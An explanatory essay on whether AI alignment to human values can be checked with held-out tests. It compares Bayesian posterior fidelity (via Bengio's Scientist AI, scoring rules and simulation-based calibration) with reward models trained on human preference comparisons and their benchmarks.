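# Is There a Held-Out Test for Fidelity to Human Values?

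## Two things an AI can be trained to match: evidence and human values

Value alignment research tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides it into the technical problem of getting values into a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative problem of deciding which values to put there. Both raise the question of how anyone could tell that a system had got the values right. In most of machine learning, developers answer the equivalent question by setting aside part of their data before training and checking the model's predictions against it afterwards. Testing on this *held-out data* reveals whether a model has merely memorised its examples, because memorised examples are little help with new ones. A weather model that has learned something real about weather will forecast well for days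 missing from its records. It is much less clear whether human values allow a check of this kind. A recent proposal for safer AI shows where the difficulty lies, because its designers chose a training target that can be defined mathematically.

### A target with a definition

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., February 2025) that the leading companies are building agents, systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals, and that people could lose control of them. They propose building a non-agentic "Scientist AI" instead, with no goals of its own. It would generate theories to explain what people have observed and assign probabilities to answers to questions. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

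Bayesian reasoning starts from a set of rival theories. The *prior* is the probability each theory has before the data come in. In the 2025 proposal the prior favours brevity: it falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. The *likelihood* is the probability that a theory gives to the data people actually observed. Multiply the two for each theory, rescale the results so that they sum to one, and the outcome is the *posterior*, the probabilities over theories that follow from the stated prior, the stated likelihood and the data:

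posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

Suppose two theories could explain the results of a drug trial, and one takes two more bits to write down than the other. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, the longer theory starts with a quarter of the shorter one's weight. If the longer theory makes the trial's results eight times as probable as the shorter one does, it ends with twice the weight, 2/3 against 1/3. To forecast whether the next patient will recover, a Bayesian averages the two theories' predictions by weight instead of relying only on the more probable theory. If the longer theory gives recovery a probability of 0.9 and the shorter one 0.3, her forecast is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. Bengio and his co-authors see a safety benefit in this averaging. When two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, ordinary training can settle on either, but the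 average still gives the harm some probability.

Once the inputs are fixed, that calculation has only one correct result. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n), the prior P_0 conditioned on a dataset D_n of n observations. The paper requires a training objective that equals zero when the system's answers match the posterior on every query and exceeds zero for any other set of answers, so exactly one set of answers is best. *Posterior fidelity*, how close a model's probabilities come to those of the exact posterior, therefore has a definite meaning even where nobody can compute it.

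The posterior often can't be computed exactly, because that would mean summing over every theory the language can express. A neural network would have to approximate it, and the 2026 paper sets out requirements for such a system but not a finished training procedure. Both papers acknowledge that the posterior can also mislead when data are thin or the prior is bad. The 2025 proposal leaves open which language the theories should be written in, although that choice affects which theories count as short. Two people with different priors can both calculate correctly and still disagree. Once the language and prior are chosen, the mathematics determines the right answer for the available data, but nobody has a comparable way to define the right answer for human values.

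No agreed formula defines human values. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's own overview of the project, calls them "notoriously difficult to specify", open to revision and far from universally shared. According to the 2025 proposal, it is doubtful that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every possible case. The proposal compares this to writing a law with no loopholes.

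The Scientist AI is designed to work around the gap. Before training, a processing step marks each data item either as an established fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as a record that somebody said something. It records "Torture is wrong" as the statement that a particular person said torture is wrong, which is true or false regardless of one's views on ethics. The system may still estimate whether the underlying claim is true, if such claims can be true at all, but Bengio and colleagues offer "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth". They also class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, meaning that one can at best infer their probability. At a November 2025 talk, a questioner asked how a system that screens other AIs for harm would fit into a pipeline that has to know something about human values. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency &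 Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, replied that who defines right and wrong "should be a social choice", with humans drawing the red lines.

### Scoring a probability

The forecast of 0.7 for the next patient is harder to judge than a flat yes or no. If the patient recovers, that one outcome cannot show whether 0.7 was a good forecast or 0.9 would have been better. A rule that scores forecasts over many outcomes can, as long as it does not reward exaggeration.

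A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports her actual probabilities. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents it as a game against Nature: the player quotes probabilities, Nature reveals the outcome, and the player receives a penalty that depends on both. The rule is *strictly* proper if the player expects a larger penalty from any dishonest quote than from the honest one.

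The logarithmic score is a standard example. A forecaster who gives an event probability q receives ln q if it happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Scores are never positive, and closer to zero is better. Let the event's real probability be 0.7:

| Forecast | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 | −0.765 |

Seven times in ten, the forecaster who says 0.9 scores higher than the honest forecaster, −0.105 against −0.357. The other three times she scores −2.303 against −1.204, and these larger losses make her average worse. A forecast of 0.5 is too cautious and also does worse than the honest one, averaging −0.693. Honesty gives the best average score for any probability p. The average score for a forecast q is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. *Trustworthy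 Machine Learning* (2023) completes the proof by showing that the curve is strictly concave, which makes this point its only maximum.

Counting correct forecasts is a less precise measure. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero–one score as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. This score depends only on whether a forecast fell on the correct side of a threshold, so with the threshold at one half, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 for the same event get the same score.

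The average log score on held-out data is called the *held-out log-likelihood*. It is a common measure of probabilistic models, although a good value does not by itself prove that a model is near the posterior. It can be computed only once the outcomes are known. The drug forecast, for example, can be scored after the next patient recovers or fails to.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Developers cannot directly measure how good a chatbot's answer is, so they ask people. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that raters compare pairs instead of giving marks out of ten because scores are inconsistent, since two raters may give the same answer a seven and a five, but each can say which of two answers they prefer.

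The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Training adjusts the scores until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, using the reward model in place of human raters, whose time is expensive. They can later collect new comparisons of the improved chatbot's answers and use them to refine the reward model.

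*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure as statistical inference. Nobody observes the reward, so the model infers a score that would account for the choices raters make. The Scientist AI has a somewhat similar task, since it has to reason from what people say to what lies behind it. Developers can also hold back some of the comparisons and count how often the reward model ranks the chosen answer higher. So a held-out test for values already seems to exist, but how useful it is depends on what a rater's choice is evidence of.

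### A medical answer with a mistake in it

Suppose someone taking two common kinds of blood-pressure drug, an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic, asks a chatbot what to take for back pain. One answer is warm and well organised, but it recommends ibuprofen without mentioning that combining it with those two drugs can injure the kidneys. A second answer is curt, suggests paracetamol and explains why. Suppose also that 80 out of 100 raters, none of them a pharmacist, prefer the warm answer.

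The case is invented, but research on how people read medical answers makes it believable. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 300 non-experts judged answers written by doctors and by a language model. Four physicians had first graded the model's answers for accuracy. The participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' own, and said they were strongly inclined to follow them. The language model was an early one, and 44% of its 150 answers were in the low-accuracy group. Current systems should make fewer errors, but that doesn't make the remaining errors easier for a lay reader to spot.

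People miss some errors much more often than others. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot replies, five of which the researchers had labelled wrong. No clinician checked the labels. For a wrong answer about heartburn, 76.5% of participants disagreed that it was accurate. For one about chest pain, only 41.7% disagreed, while 27.0% judged it accurate and the rest were neutral. Doctors can miss errors too. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts that contained errors.

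Suppose we train a reward model on many comparisons like the one about back pain, and it scores the warm answer above the curt one, as expected. Has it learned what the raters value?

### Three meanings of fidelity

*Value fidelity* is how closely the values a system has learned, or acts on, match those of the people it is meant to serve. This definition doesn't specify what people's values are, and the field often doesn't either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes alignment research for rarely dealing explicitly with the difference between values and preferences. Gabriel separates six things an AI might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. For testing, the last four fall into three standards, which lead to different judgments of the back-pain answer.

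*Matching recorded choices.* The reward model meets this standard because it correctly predicted that the raters would prefer the warm answer. The closest item on Gabriel's list is revealed preferences, but he means what a person's conduct shows about what she wants, and a rater's click on an answer to a stranger's medical question is weaker evidence of that. The main advantage of this standard is that the data already exist. Gabriel points out, however, that people choose things that harm them, sometimes because they don't know better, that some preferences are malicious, and that people who have had little learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment.

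*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the milder claim that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. Preferences therefore carry information about all three and can serve as proxies, though not as the target. The back-pain case fits this view. The raters like clear, kind advice and presumably also want the patient's kidneys to keep working, but their clicks recorded only that they liked the advice.

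The target may be *what people would judge on reflection*. If the raters learned about the drug interaction, most of them would probably switch. In that case, a reward model that favours ibuprofen fails to match their judgment on reflection, however well it predicted their clicks. Gabriel's informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she were rational and informed, are a target of this kind. "On reflection" can refer to a *considered judgment*, which a rater actually gives after ten minutes with a pharmacist, or an *idealized judgment*, which she would give under conditions that never occur, such as knowing every relevant fact. Gabriel notes a drawback of this approach, which is that it requires applying a corrective filter to observed preferences and so is "no longer strictly empiricist". Somebody has to decide which information to supply and what counts as reasoning well.

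*Matching what is in fact good.* Kidney damage is bad for the patient whether or not anybody finds out about it. If pharmacologists had not yet discovered the interaction, the raters could deliberate for a week with the best doctors alive and still choose ibuprofen, which would harm the patient. Full information would prevent that mistake. But it would not always lead people to choose what is good if Hume was right, as Gabriel recounts him, that a fully informed and instrumentally rational person can have any end, including harm to herself or others.

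Interests, in Gabriel's sense, belong under this third heading, and so do values if there are objective facts about them, which philosophers dispute. He concedes that scientists cannot directly observe a person's interests, though researchers can gather data on what makes lives go well. Medicine is an easy case in this respect because a blood test can show how well the kidneys are working, though not how much a week without back pain is worth compared with a small risk to them.

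It is debatable whether the actual good is a separate standard. Gabriel says that in practice an AI would have to align with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself. But he also holds that people's beliefs and conduct can be mistaken, and that AI "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". Someone who denies that there are moral facts can still call a belief mistaken if people would give it up on reflection. On that view the actual good and the idealized judgment are the same, while for a moral realist they can differ.

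In the drug trial, the forecast was scored against whether the next patient recovered. For which of the three could anyone score a system against an unseen observation: the choices people record, the judgments they would reach on reflection, or what is in fact good?

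## What held-out likelihood shows about a Bayesian posterior

The outcomes of new patients can show which of two forecasters predicts recovery better, but in general they can't show which one came closer to the posterior. Statisticians have other checks for that, most of which take a lot of resources. A test of fidelity to human values would need the features that make those checks work.

### What the average score estimates

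For a model that gives outcome y a probability q(y), the average log score over N held-out outcomes is:

held-out log-likelihood = (1/N) × [ln q(y₁) + ln q(y₂) + … + ln q(y_N)]

Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, explain what this number estimates. Suppose the process that generates the data produces outcome y with probability p(y). With unlimited test data the average would settle at its expected value, the *expected log predictive density*, or elpd:

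elpd = Σ p(y) ln q(y)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) splits this into two parts:

elpd = Σ p(y) ln p(y) − Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The first sum does not contain q, so it is the same for every model. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the process and the model, which is zero when q matches p and positive otherwise. The expected score is therefore a constant minus a distance of sorts, and the model with the higher expected score is closer to the process. (For continuous quantities such as blood pressure, integrals replace the sums.)

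The earlier drug forecasts illustrate the split. When the real probability of recovery is 0.7, the constant is −0.611, which is also the honest forecaster's average score. The forecaster who says 0.9 averages −0.765, and the difference of 0.154 is her Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant cancels when the two scores are compared, so testers can rank models without knowing the real probabilities.

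A finite test set gives only an estimate of elpd. The standard error is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the individual log scores, and the average plus or minus two standard errors is an approximate 95% interval. Deshpande and colleagues call one model better only if its whole interval lies above the other's. By that rule, separating the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 would take about 330 patients. With 100 patients, the intervals would usually overlap.

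The derivation assumes that the test outcomes are independent draws from the process of interest. If all the patients came from one ward, under one doctor, their outcomes would tend to be correlated, and the formula would give too narrow an interval. The derivation assumes nothing about the model, so even a badly wrong model can receive a fair score for its predictions.

### Better scores from worse posteriors

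Researchers often use the held-out score to decide which of several approximations is closest to the exact posterior. Deshpande and colleagues tested that practice on a straight-line regression. They generated 100 points around a line with a slope of 1, increasing the scatter from left to right, and fitted a model that assumed constant scatter. Under that model, the exact posterior's 95% interval for the slope is [0.63, 1.07].

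They then took a very close approximation to this posterior and stretched it in stages, scoring each version on 10,000 new points. The score improved as the approximation got worse. The version with the best score gave an interval of [−0.29, 1.99], which includes zero and is about five times as wide as the exact one. An analyst who chose her approximation by its held-out score would therefore not conclude that the two variables are related, although she would have if she had used the exact posterior.

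The stretching was artificial, but ordinary tuning can have the same effect. In a second example, the researchers fitted a straight line to 500 points from a curve, using SWAG, an off-the-shelf method that builds an approximate posterior from the path an optimiser takes during training. The user must set SWAG's learning rate, and might well choose the one with the best held-out score. Of the five rates the researchers tried, that one produced the worst approximation. Its interval for the slope was [−4.46, 0.74], compared with [−1.96, −1.79] for the exact posterior.

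In both examples the score favoured too much uncertainty, but it can also favour too little. In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) trained small neural networks on data with no inputs between −1 and 1. Their reference method was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples settings of a network's parameters and, if run long enough, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. HMC's predictions were appropriately uncertain in the gap. Probabilistic backpropagation, a cruder method, made the same average predictions but with far less uncertainty there. On test points spread evenly across the whole range, including the gap, probabilistic backpropagation scored better, at −0.25 compared with −0.42 for HMC.

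The crude method did well by luck, because the curve passed through the hole about where the method had predicted. On another dataset, whose variation suited the network's prior, the crude method scored −106.78 and HMC scored −1.40. The held-out score was a better guide to the posterior on that dataset, but still not a reliable one.

The overconfidence would matter for a system like the Scientist AI, whose safety case relies on keeping some weight on theories that predict harm. A method that grows confident where it has no data can lose that weight, and its held-out score may go up when that happens.

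### Why the score and the posterior come apart

Held-out data come from the world, so held-out likelihood measures how well a model predicts the world, not how closely it matches the exact posterior. If the exact posterior predicts poorly, an approximation can score higher by moving away from it.

In the regression, the model assumed too little scatter, so the exact posterior's predictions were too narrow for the real data. The stretched versions overstated the uncertainty about the slope, which partly made up for the first mistake by widening their predictions enough to cover more of the points. In the neural network example, the prior allowed for wilder curves than the real one, so the exact posterior was more uncertain than it needed to be, and the crude method gained by being less uncertain.

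Deshpande and colleagues also found that some approximations scored clearly better than the exact posterior in a regression where the form of the model was exactly right. The regression had ten data points and real parameter values of −2 and −1. The approximations scored better partly because the prior treated that pair of values as unlikely, with only about one draw in forty lying further out. With ten observations, the exact posterior still leans towards the prior, while a more spread-out approximation puts more weight near the real values. The discrepancy should fade as data accumulate, provided the model is right. But according to Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, essentially every model is wrong in some respect.

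Broderick and colleagues distinguish failures of the model, which may describe the world badly, from failures of the algorithm, which may solve the model's equations badly. In one of their cases, a study of small loans in seven countries, the linear model could miss a nonlinear effect of credit. Separately, the computed answer could differ from what the linear model implies. A held-out score mixes the two failures together, and Yao and colleagues criticize its use for neural networks on those grounds.

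None of this makes the score a worse measure of prediction. Someone who only wants good forecasts of recovery should use the model with the better score and not worry about its posterior. Deshpande and colleagues say much the same, and object only to using the score for a different purpose.

### Comparing with a long reference run

The most direct check is to compute a very close approximation to the exact posterior, however much computation that takes, and compare less demanding methods with it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues did this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They ran HMC on a 20-layer network that sorts small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and kept 720 samples from three separate runs, or chains.

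They used two measures to compare the other methods' predictions with HMC's. *Top-1 agreement* is the share of test images for which both methods rank the same class first. *Total variation* compares all the class probabilities. For each image, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two methods' probabilities, and the researchers average this over images. If HMC gives a photograph 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and another method gives 0.9 and 0.1, the methods agree on the top class but have a total variation of 0.2.

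| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 | 70.91% |
| Best cheaper sampler | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 | 76.43% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 | 76.99% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 | 75.40% |
| One network, ordinary training | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 | 71.04% |

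The agreement and total variation in the HMC row compare one chain with the other two, so they show roughly how close a perfect method could be expected to come. Among the samplers that need less compute, the best one matches HMC's accuracy almost exactly, but its probabilities are noticeably further from the reference than HMC's chains are from each other, a difference that accuracy alone would not reveal. The last column shows that fidelity and performance don't always go together. When the test images were blurred or had noise added, HMC was the least accurate method, slightly worse than a single network with ordinary training.

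The run needed 512 of Google's specialised AI chips. It took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The researchers call HMC impractical for most realistic uses. Even with that much computation, they could not guarantee that the chains had converged. A chain can in principle miss a region that holds most of the posterior's probability, and its output may show no sign of it. Their diagnostics looked good for the network's predictions and less good for its individual parameters.

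Other researchers can at least reuse the HMC samples. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, scored newer methods against them and found that ensembles of approximate posteriors came closer to HMC than ensembles of ordinary networks did. They note that critics doubt the HMC reference because its chains agree too little with one another. For larger networks, including one that classifies text, they reported accuracy and calibration but not distance from the posterior, which is typically intractable to measure at such sizes.

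### Simulating worlds from the prior

Another approach is to simulate the test data from the theories themselves. A computer picks one of the two drug-trial theories according to their prior probabilities, 1/5 for the longer and 4/5 for the shorter. It simulates a trial from that theory, then one more patient. After many repetitions, we keep only the runs in which the simulated trial exactly matches the real one. The longer theory will have generated two thirds of these runs, and the extra patient will recover in 70% of them. These proportions follow from how the simulation is set up, so they hold even if neither theory describes the real drug.

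In these simulated worlds, the posterior's forecast of 0.7 matches the real frequency, so a proper score will favour it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves the general result. If the tasks come from the prior and the data from the likelihood, the exact posterior's predictions have the best expected log score. The expected score of any other predictions is lower by their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior's predictions. Held-out likelihood therefore measures how closely a model's predictions match the posterior's, so long as the held-out data come from the prior and likelihood that define that posterior.

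Statisticians more often check the parameters themselves, using a procedure called simulation-based calibration. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set it out as follows:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that value, and hide the value.
3. Run the algorithm on the dataset and take, say, 99 draws from the posterior it computes.
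4. Count how many of the 99 fall below the hidden value. This count is its rank, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat thousands of times and plot the ranks.

If the algorithm is exact, every rank is equally likely. Drawing a parameter and then a dataset produces the same pairs, with the same frequencies, as drawing a dataset and then a parameter from its posterior. The hidden value is therefore one more draw from the posterior, and among 100 such draws it is equally likely to be in any position. Over 10,000 repetitions, each rank should occur about 100 times.

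The shape of the plot helps identify the error. If the computed posteriors are too narrow, the hidden value often falls outside them and the ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, the ranks bunch in the middle. A slope means the computed posteriors are too high or too low on average.

Talts and colleagues found that automatic differentiation variational inference, a popular fast approximation, fails the check even on a simple linear regression. HMC passes there, but on a standard textbook problem, estimating an effect across eight schools, it passed or failed depending on how they wrote down the same model, so a reference method can need checking too. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) also uses the check to repair posteriors. In one demonstration, they deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow and used the simulations to estimate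 the correction, which was to widen it by a factor of 3.08.

Cai and colleagues also examine simulating only from parameter values that the real data make plausible, because most draws from a prior look nothing like the real data. In a simple model that they could solve exactly, they found that even the exact posterior generally fails the check when simulations are restricted this way. It is guaranteed to pass only when the parameter values are drawn from the prior.

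### What the ranks miss

An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes the rank check, because the hidden value and the 99 draws all come from the prior and the hidden value's rank is therefore uniform. In *Assessment and adjustment of approximate inference algorithms* (2019), Yu, Nott and colleagues designed an alternative that compares means and covariances and can handle several parameters at once. They point out that it also passes such an algorithm unless the simulations are restricted to datasets resembling the real one. For this reason, *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) treats passing the rank check as necessary but not sufficient for a correct posterior. It applies the check to neural networks, using 1,000 simulated pairs and 500 draws for each.

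Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, found a way to detect an algorithm that simply returns the prior. They rank quantities that depend on the simulated data as well as the parameters, such as the likelihood each parameter value gives to the dataset. The hidden value generated the dataset, so it tends to fit the data better than random draws from the prior do. If an algorithm returns the prior, the hidden value's ranks therefore cluster near the top. With a suitable choice of quantities, the check can in principle detect any error in the posterior, but a tester with a limited number of simulations and quantities can still miss one.

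No version of the check can show that the model is true, because the check uses only data simulated from the model. Talts and colleagues recommend separate tests of the model's predictions for that purpose, and held-out likelihood is a natural choice. An analyst needs both kinds of test, since an analysis can pass either one and fail the other.

The repetitions make the check computationally demanding. Talts and colleagues ran most of their examples 10,000 times, and a map of HIV prevalence in Kenya 1,000 times. This took a few hours at most on computing clusters, because the models were small. Repeating the CIFAR-10 reference run a thousand times would be infeasible. Repeating the check takes far less computation with a network trained to produce a posterior directly from a dataset, because the network doesn't have to be refitted each time. Testers still have to generate the extra simulations.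 They have little alternative, according to the practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), because the exact posterior is unavailable for almost any realistic simulator.

### Exact answers for language models

Large language models present a more basic difficulty than the amount of computation required. Nobody has written down a prior and likelihood for all of human text, so there is nothing to simulate from and no exact answer to compare with. Agarwal and colleagues write, "Natural language offers no ground-truth posterior". They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial tasks that do have one, and called these tasks Bayesian wind tunnels.

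In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with another, and the network receives the pairs one at a time and must predict the next. After twelve pairs, eight symbols remain unused, and the exact posterior gives each a probability of 1/8. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes and the network trained on only 100,000, so it could not have memorised the answers. On 2,000 new sequences, its probabilities for unseen symbols differed from the exact ones by a total variation of 0.027. On a second task, tracking a hidden state that changes over time, the total variation was 0.018. These results concern the network's predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about a posterior over the network's own parameters.

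The networks had fewer than three million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, July 2026) extended the method and also tried it on frontier models. Its tasks require choosing between kinds of rule. With 16 symbols, the hidden rule might be a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps round at 16, or any one-to-one code. If the two kinds start out equally probable, two input-output pairs that fit a rotation raise the probability of a rotation to 0.938, and a third raises it to 0.995.

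The frontier models behaved in a broadly Bayesian way, but their calibration error was about 55 times that of a small network trained for the task. This figure is rough because the researchers took few samples and could see only the frontier models' five most probable answers at each step, whereas they had the small network's full probabilities. Outsiders may therefore be unable to measure a commercial model's fidelity precisely, even on a problem whose exact answer can be written in one line.

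Success on such tasks can also be brittle. A small network learned the rotation problem well when its symbols were the numbers 0 to 15, with an average error of 0.12 bits in its uncertainty. When the numbers were replaced with arbitrary symbols that changed meaning from one sequence to the next, the network failed completely, with an error of 1.28 bits, even though a key gave the symbols' order and the exact posterior was the same apart from the labels. Making the network 112 times larger did not help. The network could still learn rules that don't depend on arithmetic.

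### Four conditions for a working check

The checks that do measure posterior fidelity depend on four conditions, and we can use the same conditions to judge a proposed test of value fidelity.

1. *The target has a definition that does not depend on a judge.* Once people have chosen a prior and a likelihood, a panel of statisticians who disliked the resulting posterior could not vote to change it.

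2. *The test outcomes come from the target.* Real patients test predictions about real patients. To test a posterior, the outcomes have to come from the prior and likelihood that define it. The regression example broke this condition, which is how an interval five times too wide got the best score.

3. *The score is proper.* Strictly proper, in fact, which rules out top-1 agreement, a measure as coarse as counting correct forecasts. The basic rank check also falls short, because an algorithm that has learned nothing from the data can pass it.

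4. *There are small cases with exact answers.* These allow people to test the test. Deshpande and colleagues could show that the held-out score had picked a bad posterior only because they knew the right interval from another source. Going from small cases to large ones still takes an assumption, and the network that could rotate numbers but not symbols is a reason to be careful with it.

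## Preference accuracy: a held-out likelihood for recorded choices

A rater's choice between two answers is an observable outcome, so developers can use a proper scoring rule to evaluate the probabilities a reward model assigns to unseen choices. This provides a held-out test of how well the model matches recorded choices. It is less clear what a good result implies about a chatbot later trained with that reward model.

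### From rewards to probabilities

The number a reward model gives to an answer is its *reward*. Most reward models convert rewards into probabilities with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If two answers to the same prompt have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater chooses A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the *logistic function* of the gap between the rewards. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward.

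Giving each answer a single reward also links the predictions for different pairs. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A must lead C by two, which means that 88% of raters should choose A over C. Real raters may not be this consistent, but the held-out score is still fair if they aren't.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give the loss that developers usually minimise in training. With σ for the logistic function, it is the average over recorded pairs of:

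−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The term σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss, averaged over unseen pairs and with its minus sign removed, is the held-out log-likelihood. The outcomes being predicted are raters' clicks instead of patients' recoveries.

In the back-pain example, 80 out of 100 raters chose the warm answer that recommends ibuprofen. The average log score is highest when the forecast matches the share of raters who chose the answer, so the best forecast is 80%. A reward model that makes this forecast scores the ibuprofen answer ln 4, or about 1.39, points higher than the safer one, and its log score averages −0.50. A model that gave the safer answer a 90% chance of being chosen would average −1.86.

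The scoring rule works properly here because lay people generate the data by clicking on answers. Someone must choose the raters, prompts and instructions, much as a Bayesian must choose a prior. After that, the share of raters who would pick each answer is a fact, and the log-likelihood tests predictions of that share.

### Equal accuracy, different log loss

*Log loss* is the held-out log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Preference accuracy depends only on which of the two answers gets the higher reward. *Calibration* measures how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated model gives answers an 80% chance of being chosen, raters choose them 80% of the time.

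Suppose that 80% of raters agree on the better answer in every test pair. Four reward models put that answer ahead by different amounts:

| Gap | Probability for the popular answer | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% (guessing) | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 80% | 0.664 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
| 4 | 98% | 80% | 0.818 |

The last three models have the same accuracy, but the one with a gap of 1.39 has the lowest log loss because its probability is right. The model with a gap of 4 picks the popular answer every time, but it is so overconfident that its log loss is worse than guessing would give. Good calibration doesn't show that a model has learned anything. If the answers appear in random order, raters choose the first one half the time, so the model that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated.

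Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Some models learned from one part and others from both. Even when models trained on both parts ranked a pair correctly, their rewards tended to be closer to zero than those of the single-part models. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as weaker calibration, but it could also be justified caution. Accuracy cannot distinguish the two.

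Benchmarks nevertheless rely mainly on accuracy. One practical advantage is that accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, which varies enormously between models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) measured how much five models' rewards changed when a sentence about a worker switched from "he" to "she". The average change was 0.002 points for one model and 27 points for another, mostly because the two use different scales.

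### What the benchmarks contain

RewardBench, released in 2024, uses simple pairs of answers to test chat, reasoning and safety. The best models now score close to the maximum, and one 70-billion-parameter model, INF-ORM, scores 95.0%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes its harder successor, RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Except in the ties category, each case has one chosen answer and three rejected ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

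*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes several other benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can spot the better answer despite distracting differences in length, formatting and style. JudgeBench focuses on factual and logical correctness. One part of PPE has 16,038 pairs that record human preferences, and another has 2,555 prompts from tasks with verifiable answers, such as maths problems.

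Many labels in these benchmarks do not record a rater's choice. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways to produce a rejected answer: take it from a smaller model, insert an error, or pick one that people or language models rated lower. For the back-pain pair, a benchmark that inserts errors would label the paracetamol answer as chosen and one built from lay raters' clicks would label the ibuprofen answer as chosen, so no reward model could be right on both. An accuracy figure may therefore measure how well a model predicts raters, how well it detects mistakes, or a mixture of the two.

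*Skill-RM* (2026) gives percentage scores for several leading reward models:

| Reward model | Method | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Outputs a number | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Outputs a number | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| RRM-32B | Reasons in writing first | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | Applies a written rubric | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |

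Scores on RM-Bench have risen sharply. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a variant of the Skywork model at 96.0% overall and 93.5% on the hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer. Several older models scored below chance (50%) on those pairs.

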